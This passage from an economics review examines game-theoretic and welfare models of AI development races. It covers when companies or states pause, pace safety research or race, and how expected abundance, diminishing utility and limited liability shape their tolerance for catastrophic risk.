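Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people now believe a disaster would be worse. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government considers avoiding a disaster several times as important as winning. Whether C reaches the threshold for a pause also depends on the size of the prize, because C is the cost of disaster relative to the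 value of winning. If a disaster would be twice as bad as winning is good, and the value of winning then doubles, C falls from 2 to 1. At W = 1 and σ = 0.1, that drop makes a race certain where a pause had been possible.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. The harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. Suppose a rival will release its AI next month if a company doesn't release its own today, and either system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The company faces the same 20 percent chance whatever it does, so the harm can't affect its choice. The harm matters in Roussel and colleagues' model because a state that pauses may still win, and its AI would then be safer. Which model fits better depends on how much safer a company can make its AI by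 waiting, and on how likely it is to win if it waits.

The moratorium model describes states, but its formulas can also describe a company whose shareholders care only about money. In a disaster, they would lose only the prize, so C is zero. Suppose two such companies are equally capable and σ is 0.1. If one paused, the other would pause too only if W were below about 0.39. If one raced, the other would pause only if W were below about 0.10, meaning that it expected to keep at least 90 percent of the value of winning even if it lost.

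## Does the prospect of explosive growth make waiting harder?

In several recent models, a company's willingness to wait depends more on how fast its profits would grow than on how large they are. A company that earns $100 billion a year and expects to earn $105 billion next year has a lot to lose and little to gain by hurrying. A company that earns $1 billion and expects to earn $3 billion has much less money at stake, but if it stood still for a year, it would earn only a third of what it could have.

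### When should a company stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep improving a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. In their August 2026 revision, they assume that a firm that stops can't start again and that the risk of disaster disappears once all firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it has already built.

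If its rival stands still, a firm should therefore continue as long as:

**(rise in profit from a little more capability) / (current profit) > hazard rate**

Suppose a firm makes $10 billion a year. One more step would raise this to $12 billion but has a 10 percent chance of wiping out its profits. Taking the step is worth $10.8 billion a year on average, so the firm takes it. If the step raised profit by only 5 percent, it would be worth $9.45 billion, and the firm would not take it. Multiplying all these profits by 1,000 would change neither decision.

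One of the paper's examples separates two sources of growth. More capability makes a firm's product more valuable and wins customers from the rival. In the table below, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit of capability. The last column follows from the paper's formula.

| Growth from a better product | Extra growth from taking customers | Capability at which both firms have stopped, at the latest |
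|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3, with all profits 1,000 times larger | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

Firms can even stop sooner when customers are willing to pay more. In another example, two firms sell the same product, and capability lowers the cost of making it, which starts at 1. The hazard rate is still 0.5. If no customer would pay more than 3, the firms may continue until they have cut the cost by two thirds. If the limit is 5, they stop by the time they have cut it by 44 percent, and if it is 9, they don't start. Firms that can charge high prices already have large margins, so a further cost cut raises their profit by only a small proportion. Adding customers who pay the same prices makes no difference, because it multiplies all profits equally.

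The two kinds of large market differ in when companies earn the money. A company that can already earn most of the available profit with its current technology has little reason to take another risk. If nearly all the profit depends on capabilities the company has yet to build, each advance could multiply its income.

AI companies currently look more like the second kind. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times what it had been a year earlier. If profit grew in the same proportion, and stopping meant giving up all that growth for good, a purely profit-seeking company would stop only if the chance of disaster over the year were above about 93 percent. This overstates the loss from stopping, because some of the growth came from customers starting to use existing models. But the calculation also leaves out the customers that a company would lose to its rivals if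 it stopped.

In this model, where firms stop depends on how much profit each step adds compared with the danger it brings, so faster research alone doesn't change it. If AI doubled the speed of research, profits would grow twice as fast, but firms would also take dangerous steps twice as often. In the scenario that Gan models, both the profit and the danger from each step rise towards the end. The second half of the increase in capability takes only the last three of 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. A company would therefore give up the most profit by stopping at the time when stopping was most useful.

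### Seeing the rival stop, and trusting it to

The limits in the table above hold only if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. A firm that reaches the limit then knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If the news takes time to arrive, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that stops first loses customers in the meantime and still faces the danger from its rival's work.

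Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which the hazard rate is 1 and both firms would be better off if they both stopped immediately. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's, and the discount rate is 0.1. If news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone. If profit instead grows at a rate of 0.8, the limit by the same formula is fewer than six periods, so firms that expect faster growth need to be able to check on each other much sooner.

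They also need more trust. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. At low levels of trust, both firms always race. At intermediate levels they may stop together, but neither will go first. At high levels, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is otherwise likely to keep racing. With an average delay of two periods, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

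| Growth rate of profit with own capability | Both firms always race if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below | Stopping first can pay if that chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 43% |

The thresholds are this low only because the example assumes an extreme hazard rate of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each period. The increase from one row to the next is more informative than the thresholds themselves.

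When trust is very low, a moderately fast monitoring scheme could do more harm than a slow one. Suppose growth is 0.5 and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to reach its rival, the firms can still stop at the same moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they can't, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, a firm can stop first without losing too much, since a willing rival will soon follow.

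### Keeping pace with safety research

Companies rarely consider stopping for good and more often discuss slowing down until safety research catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models the choice to slow down. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time, while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety, and none otherwise.

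A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. If both advance together, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β.

Suppose the two firms are level, safety has kept up with them, and the hazard beyond the safe limit is a constant h. If r is the discount rate, their payoffs for each dollar of current profit are:

**Both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))**

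**Both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)**

Racing is worth more than pacing when h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth the firms get by going at full speed instead of at the speed of safety. Below this cutoff, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing.

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from a firm's best response to a rival that always races. If the firm is at the front and slows to speed g, it loses (1 − g)α of profit growth but escapes the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above this cutoff, escaping it is worth more than the lost growth, so racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

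With safety advancing at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are:

| α | β | Firms can't sustain pacing if the hazard is below | Firms can't sustain racing if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Faster growth leaves firms able only to race in more cases. At a hazard of 0.75, two firms with α = 2 and β = 1 could pace if each expected the other to. If α rises to 4, they can no longer pace at that hazard. They also race if α and β both double, as would happen if all research, including safety research, became twice as fast. This differs from *Racing to Ruin* because the danger here depends on how long capability stays ahead of safety, so faster progress brings more profit per month of exposure.

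Growth also shortens the time firms are willing to wait. Suppose both firms are already ahead of safety, with α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 2 and a hazard of 0.75. A period is the time a firm needs to add one unit of capability at full speed. The formulas imply that the firms would pause for up to 0.14 periods to let safety catch up. If α rises by a fifth, to 2.4, they would pause for only 0.03 periods. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race, even though they would have paced from a safer starting point.

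A similar problem arises when companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the same example, firms that start level with safety can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than 0.43 periods. With α at 2.4, the limit is 0.08 periods. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

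Faster safety research could offset some of this. If α rises from 2 to 4 while β stays at 1, but safety research also speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8 of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.6 and 0.8, close to the original 0.5 and 1. This would require AI to help safety researchers more than it helps capability researchers, because g measures the speed of safety research relative to the fastest possible development.

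Impatience matters too if the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead. The worst danger then comes late in the race, and impatient firms give it less weight, so greater patience favors pacing. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

### When each firm's gain is the other's loss

In the fourth row of the table, where α = 2 and β = 1.9, the range in which pacing is impossible almost vanishes, even though competition looks fiercer than in the first row. Each firm's progress harms its rival almost as much as it helps the firm itself. Two firms that race together therefore gain very little, and even a small hazard outweighs that gain.

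Two companies fighting over a fixed number of customers have a better reason to slow down together than two companies whose market is growing explosively, so market capture doesn't always work against restraint. Similarly, if cigarette advertising only moved smokers between brands, a joint limit on it would save cigarette makers money without reducing their total sales.

However, companies may not slow down even if they share an interest in doing so. The upper cutoff in the fourth row is still 1, because a firm that slows down alone gives up as much growth as before. At a hazard of 0.5, the companies could keep pacing indefinitely, or they could race until a disaster happens.

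The fourth row also keeps α fixed, which may be unrealistic because a company that takes more customers from its rival usually earns more itself. If α and β both rise by 1, as they do between the first row and the last, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 and the upper one rises from 1 to 1.5. Pacing is then possible at the same hazards as before, but racing can persist at higher ones. This agrees with *Racing to Ruin*, where stronger competition for customers let the firms continue for longer.

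### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough hazard usually holds firms back. The harm from a disaster has no such effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where it cancels out of the decision to deploy. Two players are close to finishing AGI, and the first to deploy it wins a prize V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability q. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. When the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

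**Deploy first: qV − (1 − q)D − I**

**Let the rival deploy: −(1 − q)D**

A player therefore deploys as soon as qV, the probability that deployment is safe times the value of the prize, exceeds I, the cost of deploying. If deployment costs $10 billion and is 80 percent likely to be safe, the player deploys once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion, whether a disaster would cost it $100 billion or $100 trillion.

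That can mean deploying at an expected loss. With a $20 billion prize and a $100 billion disaster, going first loses $14 billion on average, while letting the rival go first loses $20 billion. Without a rival, the player would wait until the prize exceeded $37.5 billion. The paper calls the range between the thresholds with and without a rival the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because only the upper threshold rises. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, only firms in a crowded industry race at an expected loss.

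Growth makes the problem worse because a fast-growing prize reaches the threshold for deployment early, when less safety research has been done. The paper assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with time spent on research. For illustration, suppose the prize starts at $5 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and each year of safety research removes 18 percent of the remaining chance of disaster. If the prize grows by 22 percent a year, a player deploys after about five and a half years, when the chance of safe deployment is 67 percent. If the prize nearly triples every year, the player deploys after less than two years, when the chance is 31 percent.

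The prospect of a worse disaster can even speed up deployment if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes that its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. If a disaster would cost the player $100 billion, deploying first instead of letting the rival do so cuts its expected loss from $30 billion to $20 billion. That $10 billion saving alone covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first however small the prize.

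The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that decides not to attack can usually expect peace. The harm from war then counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive. A company that decides not to deploy AGI can't expect similar safety if its rival is about to deploy.

### Which assumptions divide the models

In the preemption model, if a firm does not deploy, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so waiting does not reduce the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leading firm that slows down does reduce the danger, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too.

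How hard it is to wait also depends on how many decisions the players make. In the preemption model, a single deployment ends the game, so a player that holds back can't expect anything in return. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other. Their second paper shows that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, provided racing is itself an equilibrium and is worth less to them than pacing. The firms also earn while they pace, whereas a player that loses the preemption game keeps almost none of the prize.

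*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that in a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, two players can both hold back if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Those players choose before the race has started, when each can still hope that the other will cooperate. The paper's own preemption model starts later and assumes that the rival will accelerate.

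Today's AI companies release one model after another and can see most of what their rivals release. This is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. The preemption model would fit better if companies came to believe that a single system would decide everything, especially if they were building it in secret. The expectation of explosive growth could produce that belief by making the next few months seem more important than all the years after them.

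Fudenberg and Koh's own results can move in the same direction. In one variation on *Racing to Ruin*, they suppose that dangerous technology stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then compares growth in profit with:

**(increase in the hazard rate from a little more capability) / (discount rate + hazard rate)**

Suppose the discount rate is 0.05, and one more unit of capability would raise the hazard rate by 0.02 and profit by 10 percent. The firm compares the profit gain with the increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard rate. If the current hazard rate is 0.05, that fraction is 20 percent, which exceeds the profit gain, so the firm stops. If the current hazard rate is 0.35, the fraction is only 5 percent, and the firm continues. A firm that expects to be destroyed soon has little future left to protect, so it would stop only if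 more capability raised the hazard rate sharply.

Waiting can also let a firm learn from a rival's experiments, a benefit that all these models omit. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back for this reason, but that a first-mover advantage can also make them deploy AI too early. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related. A firm can learn from a rival's accident only if it survives the accident, so this reason for waiting applies better to ordinary failures than to the disasters in the other models.

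### A near prize and a distant one

A fast-growing industry may also bring the prize closer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect of distance to the prize by simulating 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some teams always work safely and some never do. Others start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

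In the main example, the winner gets a prize of 10,000. The two teams also share an income of 4 each round, and working safely costs a team 1 per round. An unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary income. An unsafe team always beats a safe one to the prize, and two teams of the same kind share it. Safe teams therefore earn half a prize against each other and nothing against unsafe teams. If s is the speed of unsafe work, safe behavior spreads through the population only when the risk of disaster is above:

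**1 − 1/(3s)**

With s = 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent. But two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams work unsafely even though they would earn more if they all worked safely.

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and teams care mainly about their ordinary income. If nobody checks for unsafe work, teams that copy their rival's last move outcompete unsafe teams once the risk is above 25 percent. An unsafe team can exploit such a rival for only one round before the rival becomes unsafe too.

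In the original model, only the careless team suffers in a disaster. When Han and colleagues make its rival suffer equally, the risk above which safe behavior spreads stays at 78 percent for the near prize and rises from 25 to 50 percent for the distant one. A distant prize still favors safety, but by less. More teams make the race for the near prize more dangerous. With five, safe behavior spreads only when the risk is above 94 percent, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

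The size of the prize matters here only relative to ordinary income and the length of the race. A prize has the same effect if it is ten times larger but takes ten times as long to reach. A company that expects to reach AGI in two years instead of twenty may therefore cut corners on safety even if its estimate of the prize hasn't changed.

Han and colleagues also conclude that, in the near race, when the risk is below 33 percent, unsafe work is best for all the competing teams, who share the prize if things go well. This conclusion doesn't consider people outside the race, who might disagree that unsafe work is best at a risk of, say, 30 percent.

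## Could expected abundance make developers more careful?

People rarely consider twice as much money twice as good, though they do in most models of AI races. An extra $100,000 a year would change the life of someone who earns $50,000 but make almost no difference to a billionaire. If AI makes everyone far richer, the people who run AI companies may care less about having the largest fortune and more about avoiding a disaster that would leave them with nothing.

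### A thousand times more to share

The engineer Drexler (2018) made this argument in a talk to effective altruists. Suppose two parties each hold 0.5, and then the total grows and one party takes 90 percent of it. If the new total is 1.5, the other party falls to 0.15. If the new total is 1,000, the other party gets 100, which is 200 times what it had before.

Drexler thinks taking everything would leave the winner only slightly better off than sharing, and the attempt would start a conflict that could leave all parties worse off. Each party therefore does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. The reasoning is similar in a race to build AI, except that the danger comes from unsafe AI instead of conflict.

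With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare, whether it is from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose an AI company's owner has wealth of 1 today, and AI will create a total of M. The owner can safely have half of M, or race for all of it and risk a disaster that returns them to today's wealth. The highest chance of disaster they would accept, p, comes from:

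**(1 − p) × log M = log(M/2), so p = log 2 / log M**

| Future wealth compared with today's | Accepted risk, logarithmic utility | Accepted risk if twice the money is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30% | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% | 50% |

In this example, p is also the gap between winner and loser, measured in welfare instead of money. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled, the leader can be safer when this gap is smaller. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, a tenfold increase in wealth, shared equally, would make it almost completely safe.

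These results depend on the loser getting half. If the loser gets less, the owner accepts more risk:

| What the loser gets | Accepted risk if the world is 1,000 times richer | Accepted risk if it is 1,000,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the total | 10% | 5% |
| A tenth | 33% | 17% |
| A hundredth | 67% | 33% |
| Only today's wealth | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |

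In the last row, losing the race is as bad for the owner as a disaster, so any chance of winning is worth taking. Abundance makes this owner more careful only if the owner would share in it even after losing. That could happen if the losing company keeps a good business, or if the owner's other investments grow with the economy. An owner who expects one company to take nearly all the new wealth can't count on either.

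*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article that sets out Drexler's argument in more detail, adds that people must weigh the whole increase in a single decision. AI companies usually decide about one model at a time. A thousandfold increase takes three tenfold steps, and an owner who looked only one step ahead would accept a 30 percent risk at each, if a disaster undid only the latest step. Together, the three steps would carry a 66 percent chance of disaster, but the same owner would accept only a 10 percent risk for the whole increase at once.

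### How much risk is a richer world worth?

Logarithmic utility may still exaggerate how much rich people want more money. As *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* points out, most people with $100,000 a year to spend would be much keener to double that than to double a windfall of $100 million. Economists use a number, γ (gamma), to measure how quickly extra money loses its value. When a person's wealth doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

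*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In the 2023 working paper's simplest model, a society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American today, and this multiple rises as people get richer. The society should stop when the multiple reaches 10, the ratio of growth to risk.

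If γ is 1, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, and they should never switch it on.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, followed by faster growth forever if people survive. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the society should accept:

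| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth immediately | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little when γ is 2 because welfare then has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and life at today's average consumption is 6, no amount of money can raise welfare above 7. A society that would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of death to reach 7. Jones's figure is half of that because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that gain anyway.

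Ordinary growth also weakens the case for risk in the first model. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's paper by letting the economy keep growing by 2 percent a year after people switch the AI off. In one case, this cut the best period of use from 37 years to 15. But people who accept little risk don't necessarily gain from waiting. Houlden found that a six-month pause that made AI 5 or 10 percent less dangerous raised welfare only when γ was low. When γ is high, people would run the AI only briefly anyway, so making it slightly safer helps less and may not make up for the delay in growth.

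Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a society should be far more cautious still. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the society in their model would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only 0.28 percent if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2. The two small figures depend on how they measure welfare. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, so their welfare is already almost at its ceiling. Jones instead bases the value of life on what Americans give up for safety, which seems a better guide to the risks people would take.

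As an illustration, Jones's welfare scale can also be applied to an owner in a race. The owner can either race for all the wealth of a richer world, at the risk of dying in a disaster, or accept a safe outcome in which they get half of the total or only today's wealth.

| Future wealth compared with today's | γ = 1, alternative is half | γ = 1, alternative is today's wealth | γ = 2, alternative is half | γ = 2, alternative is today's wealth |
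|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.3% | 28% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 5.4% | 54% | 0.014% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.5% | 70% | Under 0.0001% | 14% |

Greater abundance makes the owner more careful if losing means getting half, and less careful if losing means staying at today's wealth. If γ is 2, greater abundance soon stops making the owner less careful, because the owner is already close to the ceiling. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. An owner with a γ of 2 who put the chance at 10 percent would refuse to race in the first case but would race in the second.

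People who value their lives this highly should be willing to pay a lot for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. In Jones's main calculation, a society should spend 15.8 percent of its income on reducing existential risk from AI for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. This share is lower if the risk is smaller or the spending is less effective, but it is at least 1 percent in most of the cases Jones considers.

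A company can't collect that $100,000 from everyone it protects, so its safety budget may be far smaller. Fear of extinction could also make people less willing to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites other work by Growiec and Prettner, in which people who face a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

### If AI also lengthens lives

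The last column of Jones's table assumes that AI improves medicine enough to halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If γ is 2, the accepted risk of extinction rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. The increase is large because extra years of life, unlike extra money, don't lose value in Jones's model as people get richer.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this further by considering only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could give them about 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. If the superintelligence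 added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the same calculation gives a limit of about 44 percent. Diminishing returns to longer life make less difference. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 for years of life, taken from health economics research, and applying it without discounting lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

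In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve while people wait. The best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Diminishing returns make the best wait somewhat longer. Even someone who believes that delay causes deaths may therefore want a company to take time to test a dangerous system after building it.

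In a reply called *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and doesn't mention consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a strong objection to basing policy on Bostrom's calculation, but it is less reassuring about companies, since a founder who reasons as Bostrom does can act without anyone's consent. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, because they will die fairly soon anyway, while humanity could last for a very long time.

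Wanting to save lives is a better reason to speed up the whole industry than to beat a particular rival. A cure for aging saves lives no matter which company discovers it, as long as that company makes it widely available. If a company's closest rival is one month behind, testing its AI for three months delays the cure by only one month, because the rival gets there first. A founder who cares mainly about saving lives should therefore value winning only slightly more than losing to that rival, but may still oppose a rule that delays every company by three months.

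### Who is taking the risk?

These calculations describe people, but companies often act for shareholders who have most of their money elsewhere. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has 1 percent of their wealth in an AI company. They would accept an even chance of losing that stake or gaining 1.01 times as much. An owner with 99 percent of their wealth in the company would want a possible gain of 100 times the stake. The first investor is almost risk-neutral, meaning they care almost entirely about the average result, so the first table's right-hand column describes them better than its middle one.

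However, spreading investments also gives people a reason to dislike races. Someone with equal stakes in two rival AI companies doesn't mind which wins, and would lose both stakes in a disaster. Axios expects most institutional investors to own shares in all the big AI companies. If those investors decided how companies behaved, they would have little reason to let one company endanger the others to get ahead.

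At Anthropic and SpaceX, however, founders have more say than these investors. Founders often have much of their wealth in one company, which should make them more careful with it than other shareholders are. They are also already rich, and Jones notes that people with high consumption should be much less willing to risk their lives for more of it.

Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are less afraid of existential risk than most people. They base this on the executives' public appearances and careers, not on measurements. To allow for such people, they include cases in which γ is 1 or lower. When γ is 0.7, growth is 30 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent, the decision-maker accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

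Some founders may also want things that abundance can't give to everyone, such as being first. In the original example, a disaster returns the founder to today's wealth, and a safe loser gets half of a world 1,000 times richer. If the founder also values being first as much as a tenfold increase in wealth, the risk of disaster they would accept rises from 10 percent to 33 percent. Drexler hopes that great wealth for everyone would make rank matter less, but *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that a desire for power over other people "remains problematic".

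Very large projects have a similar effect. Someone who wants to settle other planets can still use more money after meeting all their personal needs. Twice as much money would build twice as many ships, so the second half of an enormous fortune may be worth nearly as much to them as the first.

Häggström thinks Amodei is probably driven more by "glory and ambition" than by commercial motives. This is one critic's opinion and is hard to test. Even if it is true, ambition doesn't always favor speed. A founder who wants to be remembered well has a strong reason to avoid causing a disaster, but may also believe that no one else can be trusted to finish first.

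### What a company can lose

A company can't lose more than it has. Shareholders have limited liability, so if the company owes more than it can pay, they lose their shares but don't have to cover the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost others $100,000 as if it would cost only $30,000, because a court can't collect more than that.

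Suppose an AI company could cause an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and courts would make it pay for that damage, up to everything it has. For $1 billion, it can cut the chance of the accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. This prevents $5 billion of damage on average, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. A company with $200 billion would have to pay for all the damage, so the precaution would save it $5 billion on average, and it would take it. A company with $10 billion could lose only that much, so it would save $500 million on average and refuse. A company with $20 billion would break even.

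Shavell found that companies with very few assets take no care under this kind of rule, and that care rises with wealth. A poor company also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would cover damage they would never have had to pay for.

In the example, companies and courts keep working after a serious accident. A disaster that wiped out every company would leave no one to collect damages and no assets to pay them. A rich company would still have more to lose than a poor one, but neither would pay damages for the deaths of people outside it.

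Debt can make a company want to gamble even when the gamble loses money on average. Suppose a company has $100 billion and can either keep it or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with $150 billion or $30 billion. The gamble is worth $90 billion on average, so a company without debt should refuse it. But if the company owes $80 billion, its shareholders would keep $20 billion by refusing, while gambling would give them an even chance of $70 billion or nothing, which is worth $35 billion on average. The lenders bear the loss, since their expected recovery falls from $80 billion to $55 billion. Lenders who expect this may charge more interest or restrict what the company can do.

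In 2026, Google is the clearest example of a rich company with a lot to protect. Anthropic is harder to classify. It could sell new shares to pay a large claim, and a $100 billion judgment would equal only about 7 percent of its $1.5 trillion valuation. Measured by its valuation, Anthropic has plenty to lose, and the expectation of abundance has increased that amount.

But most of Anthropic's value depends on future profits, and its commitments to buy computing power are about six times its cash. These commitments are less dangerous than ordinary debt, because the company gets computing power in return and may be able to resell what it doesn't need. If demand for AI fell across the industry, however, Anthropic might have to resell that computing power at a large loss.

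A company in this position has good reason to be careful while investors expect it to do well, much as a bank with a valuable charter may take fewer risks. If it fell so far behind that its future profits would barely cover its commitments, its shareholders would have little left to lose and might prefer a risky attempt to catch up. Newcomers with little money of their own may have little to lose from the start.

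## What do experiments and other industries show?

Because economists can't run experiments on AI companies, the evidence in this section comes from experiments in which people race for small sums of money and from other fields that reward coming first. None of it involves a disaster that would destroy the prize for every competitor, so it can show how people respond to competition, but not whether a bigger prize makes them more careful because everyone has more to lose.

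### A race between pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race model by Han and colleagues into an online game. Two players, each acting as a company, choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also pays more in each round, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

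A winner who worked unsafely may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who worked unsafely in half the rounds faces a 30 percent risk. The loser keeps the small payments from each round and faces no risk of a setback.

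The table shows what a player would earn on average if both players made the same choice in every round. The figures follow from the rules of the game and its expected length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
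| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by working unsafely, whether the rival is safe or unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, a player earns more by matching the rival. Two safe players also earn far more than two unsafe ones, so both would gain from safety, but neither can secure that gain alone.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed the choices of 338. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would work more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both groups. This is surprising if players were calculating their expected earnings, because the reward for working unsafely is about a quarter as large at 90 percent.

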